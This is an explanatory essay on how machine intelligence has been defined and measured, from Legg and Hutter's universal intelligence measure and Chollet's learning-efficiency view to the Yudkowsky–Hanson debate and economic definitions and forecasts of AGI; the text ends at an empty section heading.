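AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter had already designed when he and Legg proposed the measure. It starts with every computable environment as a possibility and gives each a weight of 2^(−K). After each turn it shifts weight towards the environments that best predicted what happened. It then calculates the expected reward from every course of action and chooses the one with the highest.

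AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from work on AIXI, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that their definition of intelligence is right.

Even AIXI can't succeed everywhere. Suppose an agent must begin by turning left or right and can't turn back. Turning left earns the full reward in the guessing game and nothing in the maze or the auction, and turning right does the reverse. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it turns. Turning left scores 1/2 and turning right scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so AIXI turns left.

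AIXI is also not the best agent for any particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do better on the road because it starts with knowledge of our world, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### Changing the reference machine

Another reference machine might reverse the complexities in the table, so that the guessing game took 3 bits and the auction took 1. Agent A's score would fall to 0.125 and agent B's would rise to about 0.74, although neither agent had changed. The agent that turned left because that had been the best choice would also score 0.125, but could have scored 0.75 by turning right.

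The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this objection is that any reference machine can run a program that imitates any other, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the imitating program. But each added bit halves a program's weight. In the example, complexities change by at most 2 bits and weights by at most a factor of 4, which is enough to reverse the ranking. A 20-bit change could alter a weight by a factor of about a million.

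Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of reference machine can affect agents' relative scores, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Hibbard showed that without this restriction, someone could design a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces the game of chess and the programs for all other environments begin with eleven zeros. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and all other environments combined would have a weight of less than 1/1,000. Deep Blue would score close to the maximum, while an agent that had mastered everything except chess would score almost nothing. The same construction works for any environment.

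Even AIXI can score badly if it is built on one reference machine and scored on another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment where an agent receives no further reward once it departs from a certain policy, such as standing still. An AIXI built on this machine will stand still as long as it expects at least a little reward for doing so. It never discovers that the rule is false, because it expects to lose all future reward if it tests it. On an ordinary reference machine, this AIXI scores about as badly as an agent that always stands still. Leike and Hutter proved that, with suitable choices of reference machine, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy's score can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is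 "entirely subjective".

The result is notable because Hutter helped to create both AIXI and the measure. It also shows why acting differs from predicting. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, but a system that predicts a sequence of digits sees each digit even when it guesses wrong. A badly chosen reference machine therefore causes the predictor only a limited number of extra errors.

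A defender can object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call one of theirs unnatural because it makes every action look equally good to an agent with a limited lifetime. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Their theorem shows that the formula can't be objective until someone justifies a choice of machine, though it doesn't show that sensible choices would give real agents very different scores.

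Treating all environments equally doesn't help either, even when their number is finite. Hibbard considered all the simple machines that have a given number of internal states and never return to the same state. If they all have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, because for each environment that rewards a choice there is another, otherwise identical, that doesn't. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some critics used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that it doesn't apply because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but this makes the choice of weights more important, since agents can differ in intelligence only if the weights favour some kinds of environment over others. Hibbard wanted weights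 that reflect the physical world, in which the past is a guide to the future.

### Computability and resources

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program for each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

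Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, although they can only check for a limited number of patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence as passing an exam would have the same weakness, because someone could build a machine that passed the exam and could do little else. This is a good reply, but forecasters still need a test.

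The formula also ignores the time and computing power that an agent uses. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one would need longer than the age of the universe to choose its first action. Legg and Hutter defended this by arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The philosopher Ned Block had proposed a machine that answers every question by looking it up in an impossibly large table, as an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. Legg and Hutter wrote that if the table let the machine succeed in a huge variety of environments, they would not care how it did so.

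The rat example shows that people don't usually divide ability by brain size. Time still matters, though, because a rat that decided too slowly would starve. In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent can't fail by deciding slowly, because the environment waits for its next action.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, looked for a way to include time in the measure. Dividing an agent's reward by the time it uses fails because it favours agents that act very fast and at random. Such an agent might get 1 per cent of the available reward in a thousandth of the time that a careful agent needs to get all of it, and would score ten times as high. Schaul and colleagues proposed giving every agent the same time budget instead. The agent can use part of it to learn and decides when to start the evaluation, so early mistakes don't count against it. They also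 preferred environments that carry on while the agent is thinking.

### A test made from random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs, ran each one as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards, without calculating the complexity of any environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so the average already includes the weights.

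Their reference machine used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, to make some environments unpredictable. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

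They tested six kinds of agent. Random chose its actions at random. Freq usually repeated the action that had produced the highest average reward and ignored what it observed. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) were versions of a standard learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation, and HLQ(λ) also adjusted its own learning rate. MC-AIXI was a practical approximation to AIXI that built a model of its environment and planned ahead by simulation. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which was slow to run, faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test.

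When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order listed above, from Random in last place to MC-AIXI in first. In shorter trials all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI scored higher when Legg and Veness let it run more simulations before each action. Giving it a longer memory seemed to help only up to a point, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

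MC-AIXI's ranking therefore depends on how long the trials last, which the environments determine in the theoretical formula. Changing the size of BF's alphabet and the order of its output did not qualitatively change the results, but these were small changes to the only reference machine Legg and Veness tried. They were somewhat encouraged that the first machine they chose had worked, and called for tests on others.

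Legg and Veness's main evidence that AIQ measures intelligence is that the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. This is a reasonable check on a new test, but it can't settle a dispute between people with different expectations. The test is also unlikely to suit people. Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols. Other researchers ran a related test with small, randomly connected environments, and people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning. A forecaster who dated "human-level AI" by such a score might have to conclude that it had arrived by 2011.

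### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects the attempt to measure intelligence by adding up success. He treats skill as a product of intelligence. Developers who know a task in advance can give a system as much skill at it as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Measuring it requires specifying a range of tasks and allowing for how much they differ from anything the system has met before.

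Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. On Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. It would also score somewhat higher on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because a slow learner misses rewards in the meantime. The two definitions differ more over Block's look-up machine, which would get a very high score from Legg and Hutter. Chollet would attribute its success to the knowledge in its table, since the machine never acquires a new skill.

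Chollet also disagrees with them about measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is general only in the limited sense that physical fitness is. Fit people can swim, climb and play basketball, but they can't survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route between a few points on a map, but when they are asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that researchers have to specify a range of tasks, and that for now they can meaningfully assess only the human range.

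Chollet's proposed test would rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth, such as the fact that objects don't suddenly vanish, and would avoid language and learned symbols. Restricting the tasks excludes the kind of strange environments that caused problems for the universal intelligence measure. But someone still has to decide which human tasks to include and how much each should count, and he accepts that valuing one range of tasks over another is subjective.

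The ARC-AGI benchmarks put his definition into practice with puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems defeated the first version by using more computing power, and a second version made this harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The percentage of puzzles solved is therefore a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet defined it, and the score has to include efficiency as well.

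*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a later version that counts how many moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares that number with a human baseline. Using fewer moves means learning from less data and taking fewer risks. The count is easy to compare across people and machines, but it leaves out how much computation each move took. It also leaves out how much training the system had beforehand, although Chollet wanted any measure to control for experience.

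*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence. It also notes that a system can know more than an educated adult and still do very badly on unfamiliar reasoning problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who learns new techniques slowly may still be the right person to operate, and forecasts of AI's effects must account for existing skill as well as the capacity to learn.

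### Whether one number can rank minds

Without weights, we can rank agents only over a smaller set of environments. We would rank one agent above another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent that scored 0.4, 0.9 and 1 in the guessing game, the maze and the auction would beat agent B under any set of positive weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environments reward the first and punish the second, and others do the reverse.

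Oldenburg and colleagues' realists, who think of intelligence as one universal capacity, can treat this as a technical problem that nobody has solved yet. Their pluralists think it has no solution. Desert ants return to the nest by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works in an open desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways. A pluralist would reply that human observers impose the description "finding a path", and that the ant and the person face different problems because they have different bodies and surroundings.

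Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent too, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also describe intermediate positions. For example, someone might believe in a single underlying capacity but test each ability separately because no universal test is practical yet.

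The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel still use the word "intelligence" but reject the idea of measuring it on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* they imagine someone listing every type of mental task, weighting each one and combining the results into one score. They argue that if one such scheme, "Model X", gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an about equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result. The two reference machines in the toy case are such a pair. They make the same argument about how to weigh accumulated skill against flexible reasoning, so on their view there is no neutral way to decide between Legg and Hutter's emphasis on success and Chollet's on learning.

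How much this matters depends on how closely different abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so a single score loses less information about them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be more uneven because they work so differently from brains. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects in a huge range of conditions but can be fooled by changes to a picture that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to human optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

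Their argument shows that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but reasonable sets of weights can still agree on broad comparisons even if they produce different scores. They accept, for example, that a chess computer is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. Anyone who combines many benchmark results into one number, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, can check how much the ranking changes when they use different benchmarks.

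Claims about an intelligence explosion need a scale that shows how much more intelligent one system is than another, as well as a ranking. Universal intelligence provides such a scale, but its maximum is 1. If the average person scored 0.01, no machine could be more than a hundred times as intelligent as that person on this scale, however much it could do. Nobody knows what the average person would score, and the score would depend on the reference machine.

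## Can intelligence be defined as productivity?

An agent that achieves the same success with less time, hardware or money scores no higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a definition that would count such an agent as more intelligent, and Hanson replied that economists had a better way to deal with resources. The exchange was a small part of their long debate about AI in late 2008.

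### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

The word "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" rules out specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who has watched both could build a dam and strengthen it with a honeycomb structure.

The definition includes the word "efficient" because of natural selection, which works in many domains, producing both the bee and the beaver, but uses enormous resources to try out designs on living things. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky remarked that human engineers would produce far better designs than biology has if they too had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. A definition that ignored resources could make natural selection look as intelligent as the engineers, so he suggested dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it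 used.

One reader objected that people don't use the word "intelligence" this way. Suppose a supercomputer thinks like a child of eight, and a phone with a thousandth of its resources thinks like a child of seven. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but dividing ability by resources gives the phone a far higher score. Yudkowsky would reply that the example involves two quantities. He used "optimisation power" for an agent's raw impact and "intelligence" for how efficiently it uses its resources.

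### How a production function works

Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended a production function instead.

Suppose a workshop's production function gives a daily output of 10 × √(workers × machines) chairs. Four workers with four machines make 40 chairs. The table shows the output for other combinations.

| Workers | Machines | Chairs a day | Chairs per worker | Extra chairs from one more worker |
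|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 80 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 9.4 |

The workers are equally skilled and differ only in their equipment, but dividing chairs by workers would make those with 16 machines look four times as good as the 16 who share four machines. The last column shows the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker, which falls as workers crowd around the same machines. The elasticity of output with respect to labour, the percentage change in output when the workforce grows by 1 per cent, is about 0.5 in every row.

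The 10 at the front of the formula describes how well the workshop turns its inputs into chairs. If a better layout raised it to 12, the same four workers and four machines would make 48 chairs. Economists call this number total factor productivity, and it measures the effect of everything the formula doesn't list as an input. It is the natural place to look for intelligence in a production function, but it would also rise if the workshop bought better wood, which the formula also leaves out.

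Hanson was aware of this problem. He said the hard part was grouping many different tasks and inputs into a few categories, and in particular deciding which inputs or features count as a system's "intelligence". Researchers had already studied how people's output varies with IQ when their other inputs are roughly normal. He thought even this was difficult, and did not see how to extend it to arbitrary systems doing a very wide range of tasks.

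### What goes wrong with division

Yudkowsky soon agreed that dividing was "a very naive method" and gave an example. Two minds work on the same kind of problem with the same goal. One achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed.

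The reason is that bits are logarithmic, so the second mind's target is 2^40, or about a trillion, times as rare as the first mind's. Suppose that testing one random solution takes one operation. A trillion random tries will typically find a roughly one-in-a-trillion solution, which scores about 40 bits, so the first mind did no better than guessing. Two trillion random tries would score only about 41 bits. To reach 80 bits by guessing, the second mind would need about 600 billion times as many operations as it used.

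Dividing bits by operations also favours agents that do very little. Tossing a coin to choose between a better and a worse outcome scores half a bit on average. If the toss counts as one operation, it scores more than ten billion times as many bits per operation as either mind. Schaul and colleagues met the same problem when they considered dividing an agent's reward by the time it took.

Yudkowsky didn't think economists had escaped the difficulty. Their marginal product is also a ratio, of a small change in output to a small change in input, and he asked whether this was really much less naive. It is, because a production function allows that ratio to change as inputs change. The owner of the first workshop gets an average of 10 chairs per worker but would gain only 4.7 chairs by hiring a fifth worker, and needs the second figure to decide whether to hire.

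However, the two proposals are compatible. Hanson objected to the division, even assuming that output was measured in Yudkowsky's bits. Someone could therefore plot bits against computing operations. For blind guessing, the curve rises by one bit each time the number of tries doubles, and a better searcher's curve lies above it.

Yudkowsky conceded that he could only rank minds that use the same resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs have no ranking. A pair has no ranking when one mind does better on a small computer and the other does better on a large one. For example, one mind might score 40 bits with a trillion operations and 45 with ten trillion, while another scores 30 and 60. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that the ability to use extra resources might be a separate dimension of intelligence. The same reader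 pointed out that nobody knows how Yudkowsky's two minds would do with each other's budgets, so we can't be sure that the 80-bit mind is better.

### Which resources count?

Ranking minds with equal resources requires a list of what counts as a resource. One commenter defined a resource as anything an agent can use for several goals but can't use for the others once it has been spent on one. Money, energy and computing time qualify.

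Another commenter worried that this makes the definition of intelligence circular. Atomic nuclei contain a great deal of energy, but it is a resource only to those who know how to release it. A Roman engineer could not have used a lump of uranium as fuel. If we say that he and a modern engineer with the same lump have equal resources, we are counting something that only the modern engineer can use. If we leave the uranium out, then what counts as a resource depends on what the engineers know.

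It also matters whether a resource helps an agent to choose or to act. Memory and processing speed affect which action an agent picks. Money widens the range of available actions, since a rich person can buy a house that a poor person can't. An observer who holds only money and equipment equal will say that an AI system has become more intelligent when it computes for longer on more chips, but one who also holds the chips equal will say so only if its algorithms have improved.

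### Can market prices measure the output?

Economists usually deal with fungible goods, meaning that one unit is as good as another. If three units of steel and one of labour make a truck, any other three units of steel would do just as well. Yudkowsky objected that most products of thought are not fungible. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so every useful piece of information is unique. He asked what quantity of resources he would have used if he wrote an essay by drawing on a thousand of his memories, and how well he would have done.

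Market prices put steel, labour and essays on a single scale, so an agent's intelligence might be defined as the value of what it produces compared with the cost of what it uses. Yudkowsky replied that this only shifts the problem to whoever sets the prices, because "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." The designer of an AI faces the same problem as the hedge fund, because the AI has to judge what a new drug or an economic rescue plan is worth before any market has priced it.

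Yudkowsky also suspected that economists rarely analyse how scientists produce new knowledge from old, and asked to be corrected if he was wrong. Economists had worked on related questions for decades. The reading list *Knowledge and Intelligence as Factors of Production* (2007) recommends Zvi Griliches on research, education and productivity, and a 1971 article by Jack Hirshleifer on the private and social value of information. Hirshleifer's work partly supports Yudkowsky, since it shows that the private and social values can differ widely. For example, a trader who learns of a crop failure an hour before everyone else can make a fortune without adding to the food supply.

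Intelligence can also destroy the market in which its value would have been measured. A vaccine that wipes out a disease ends the sale of treatments for it. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would value the output of an AI, or a whole economy, that found a way to do without money. Hanson answered that markets at least help people group and measure inputs, and that Yudkowsky would have even more trouble without markets. This reply is fair, because a score in bits depends on a default distribution that observers may never agree on, while anyone can look up prices.

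Prices are less useful for judging the system that produced them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a well-organised mind should balance its resources, moving computing time between tasks until an extra second would add the same expected utility to any of them. Expected utility then works like a currency inside the mind. But if a mind values one unit of memory as highly as two units of processing, memory may be twice as useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processors. An observer can't tell which without already knowing how intelligent the mind is.

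An economy's prices likewise reflect what its members know how to do, so they can't show how intelligent the economy is as a whole. A more capable economy might value the same materials quite differently. Togelius (2024) similarly argues that a large language model would be worth little to people who mostly milk cows and harvest wheat. It could give them advice, but such an economy can support only a few advisers, and building an economy that could make good use of the model would take generations. The model's price would differ between the two economies even though its abilities would be the same.

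Economists can compare the earnings of people with different IQs, but this doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that these figures cover only the differences between humans, and asked what anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Even if ten extra IQ points raise a person's pay only slightly, that doesn't show whether a mind far beyond the human range would earn slightly more or vastly more.

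### Intelligence as a cause of economic output

Hanson challenged Yudkowsky in turn to say, as Yudkowsky understood it, what use economists would have for a general concept of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered on 30 October in a follow-up post on intelligence in economics.

He described two connections between intelligence and economics. The first is that the economy depends on intelligence. Building a truck takes intelligence because very few of the possible arrangements of steel are trucks, and a cleverer design may need less steel or labour. People also use intelligence to decide whether to buy the truck and where to invest. The second is that intelligence has an economy of its own, because time and other resources used for one line of thought can't be used for another.

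An economist might object that designing a car and trading for a hedge fund are different skills, so nothing is gained by calling both "intelligence". Yudkowsky replied by tracing both skills back to the human brain. The designer and the trader went to different schools, which grew out of different academic traditions, but human brains built all of those traditions, and human brains share most of their design. The process that produces inventions is regular enough to study, even though each invention is unique.

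One commenter asked what this would lead an economist to expect that standard economics doesn't already predict. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't answer that question. It shows that there would be no cars without intelligence, which Hanson had no reason to deny, but not how many more cars a given increase in intelligence would yield. Calculating that would require a production function with intelligence as an input.

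Another reader tried to work out an exchange rate between bits and money. If doubling a fortune relative to the market takes one bit of information that other investors lack, then beating the market by 25 per cent a year takes about a third of a bit each year. Over 50 years this adds up to 16 bits, enough to store two letters, but because the gains compound, the investor ends up with about 70,000 times as much as they would have made by matching the market. The reader added that each year's third of a bit probably came from hundreds of decisions that were right only slightly more than half the time.

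Yudkowsky and Hanson each moved towards the other's position. Yudkowsky gave up division as a serious measure. In the follow-up he also accepted that inflation-adjusted money seemed a good proxy for how well an economy has organised itself, although an economy has no single set of preferences to optimise. This fits poorly with his complaint about prices the day before. Hanson was willing to discuss output in bits and admitted that he didn't know how to apply a production function to every kind of mind. He had the stronger argument about how to treat resources. But Yudkowsky was right that a production function can't be used without a measure of output, and that prices provide one only for agents inside an economy that somebody else has already valued.

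### The definition in later work on intelligence explosions

After the exchange, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the simple ratio in a chapter on the intelligence explosion for an anthology published in 2013. They chose it because two agents can have the same optimisation power even though one achieves it more intelligently. They also hoped to avoid critics' objections to human-centred ideas of intelligence.

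The ratio is misleading when returns to resources are not linear, and they seldom are. Suppose a planner scores 40 bits with a budget of $1 million and 41 bits with $2 million, because the best uses of the money come first. The ratio falls from 40 bits per million dollars to 20.5, so the planner appears to lose nearly half its intelligence when its budget doubles. A commenter who raised this problem thought Hanson's model was more accurate for that reason. The commenter still saw a use for the word "intelligence", because more money or hardware can increase an agent's power, but getting more power from the same resources takes innovation. On this reading, intelligence is the whole relationship between resources and results, which no single ratio can describe.

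Hanson thought the definition hardly mattered to Muehlhauser and Salamon's main concern, that machines might displace people. In his 2012 comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”, he argued that conflict between generations grows whenever descendants have more capacity and different values, and that it makes little difference whether their capacity comes "from intelligence or raw physical power". This is a good point about danger, since a wasteful AI with vast resources could do as much harm as an efficient one. It is less convincing about how fast AI will improve, because a more intelligent system might design its successor, which physical power alone wouldn't enable it to do.

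Yudkowsky later centred his own analysis on that feedback. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in which investment in more computers, faster computers or better algorithms yields more cognitive labour, which is then used to design better minds. People had used the same evidence, such as human evolution and the progress of chess programs, to reach opposite conclusions about these returns, so he proposed that each side write down its assumptions as a curve of return on investment. This is close to what Hanson had recommended in 2008, because such a curve shows how much each further unit of input adds.

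## How does an economic definition of advanced AI change the forecast?

Yudkowsky and Hanson left open how to value what an arbitrary mind produces. Companies and survey designers who needed a working definition of advanced AI narrowed the question to paid work, which already has a price and a known standard of human performance. Many call a system that can do such work artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definitions differ over how much of the work an AI must be able to do, how cheaply, and whether it must actually be in use.

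### Ability, cost, use and growth

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an early economic definition in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of these jobs that they can do acceptably measures their progress. If they could do 30 jobs on a list of 100, they would be 30 per cent of the way to human level, even if no employer had bought the programs.

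However, the list of jobs changes over time. A list from 1900 would include lamplighters but no programmers. If AI took over some jobs and people moved into new ones, the fraction could fall even if no machine had got worse. Some forecasters therefore use the list from a fixed date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes one such threshold, which is reached when it becomes feasible to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025.

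OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter about quality than Nilsson's test, because the systems have to do better than people, but looser about coverage, because they could leave nearly half the work undone. The definition sets no limit on cost, so a system that audited accounts better than any accountant would count as outperforming them even if it charged a hundred times the fee.

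Surveys of experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but they don't always define it the same way. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a survey of AI researchers, used a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

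AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It tells respondents to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption" (quoted in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*). An occupation therefore counts as automatable even if regulators, unions or customers keep machines out of it.

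Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky. In 2016 he defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, for example from 3 to 30 per cent a year.

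The table compares these definitions, together with a profit threshold from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Definition | What the AI must be able to do | Must it cost less than people? | Must people use it? | Must it have a measured effect on growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | The jobs people ordinarily do, acceptably | No | No | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (2012–13 survey) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | No | No | No |
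| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work, better than people | No | No | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (2023 survey) | Every task, better than people | Yes | No | No |
| Full automation of labour (2023 survey) | Every occupation, better than people | Yes | No | No |
| Contractual profit threshold, as reported | Earn about $100 billion in profit | Only enough to earn the profit | No | No |
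| Transformative AI | Whatever it takes to change the world that much | Not stated | Yes, in practice | Yes, if the threshold is a growth rate |

Transformative AI requires the most evidence, but it doesn't have to come last. Growth might accelerate sharply while people still do many jobs. Machines might also become able to do every job before growth accelerates, if laws keep most of the machines idle.

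Forecasters don't always predict the event they have defined. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, one of the most influential forecasts of transformative AI, compares the computing power developers will be able to afford with estimates of what a human brain uses. Sarma and colleagues give its median date as about 2050. But this method estimates when developers could train such a system, and any effect on growth could come later.

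### A profit threshold in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, needed a definition of AGI because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled.

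Profit is easier to measure than the number of jobs a system could automate, but it depends on the market as well as on the system's capabilities. If rivals sold equally capable systems, competition would push prices down, and OpenAI might never earn $100 billion in profit even if its system could do every job. A much weaker system with no competitors might reach that figure sooner. The reported wording also required only the ability to earn the money, so OpenAI could have declared AGI based on a profit forecast.

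OpenAI and Microsoft have since changed the arrangement twice, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Under the original 2019 terms, OpenAI apparently made the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel had verified one. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological milestones. They did not say whether the panel still has a role.

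Far less money now depends on the word "AGI" in this contract. Anyone who had used OpenAI and Microsoft's definition to forecast when AGI would arrive would have been predicting an event that the two companies could redefine and later did.

### How far the dates move

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table gives the years by which respondents to the last three rounds, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each event.

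| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts published the next round only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they do not reflect the AI systems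 of 2025 and 2026.

Sceptics of such surveys suspect that experts always predict AGI in 15 to 25 years. Sarma and colleagues report this pattern but note that it comes from a limited set of predictions. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents expected machine intelligence in 45 years when asked in 2016 and in 18 years when asked in 2024, so the expected date became 19 years earlier. The two latest estimates do fall within the 15-to-25-year range, though, and further surveys are needed to see whether later estimates will too.

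The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving by that year one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent. These forecasts concern an effect on society and a single achievement, so they can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' dates.

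A forecast's date also depends on whether the forecaster assumes that AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then only 40 per cent. AI Impacts' 50 per cent dates already allow for the possibility that the event never happens.

Forecasts on the site Metaculus are much earlier than those in AI Impacts' surveys. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Neither question mentions employment. A weakly general system has to pass a few tests, including a conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A general system must pass a harder conversation test and be able to assemble a model car from instructions.

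Metaculus needs narrow questions because somebody must decide whether the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that narrow targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the dates on sites like Metaculus earlier than those from surveys. But the definition doesn't explain why forecasts change over time. The Metaculus AGI forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

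Some researchers think AGI already exists if the definition requires only intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. AGI already existed according to 22.3 per cent of respondents, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The poll is too small to support firm conclusions about the whole field.

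Wording can't explain all the variation between these forecasts, because different people answered at different times. AI Impacts comes closest to isolating the effect of wording, since it randomly assigned respondents to questions about either tasks or occupations.

### Why do tasks and occupations get such different dates?

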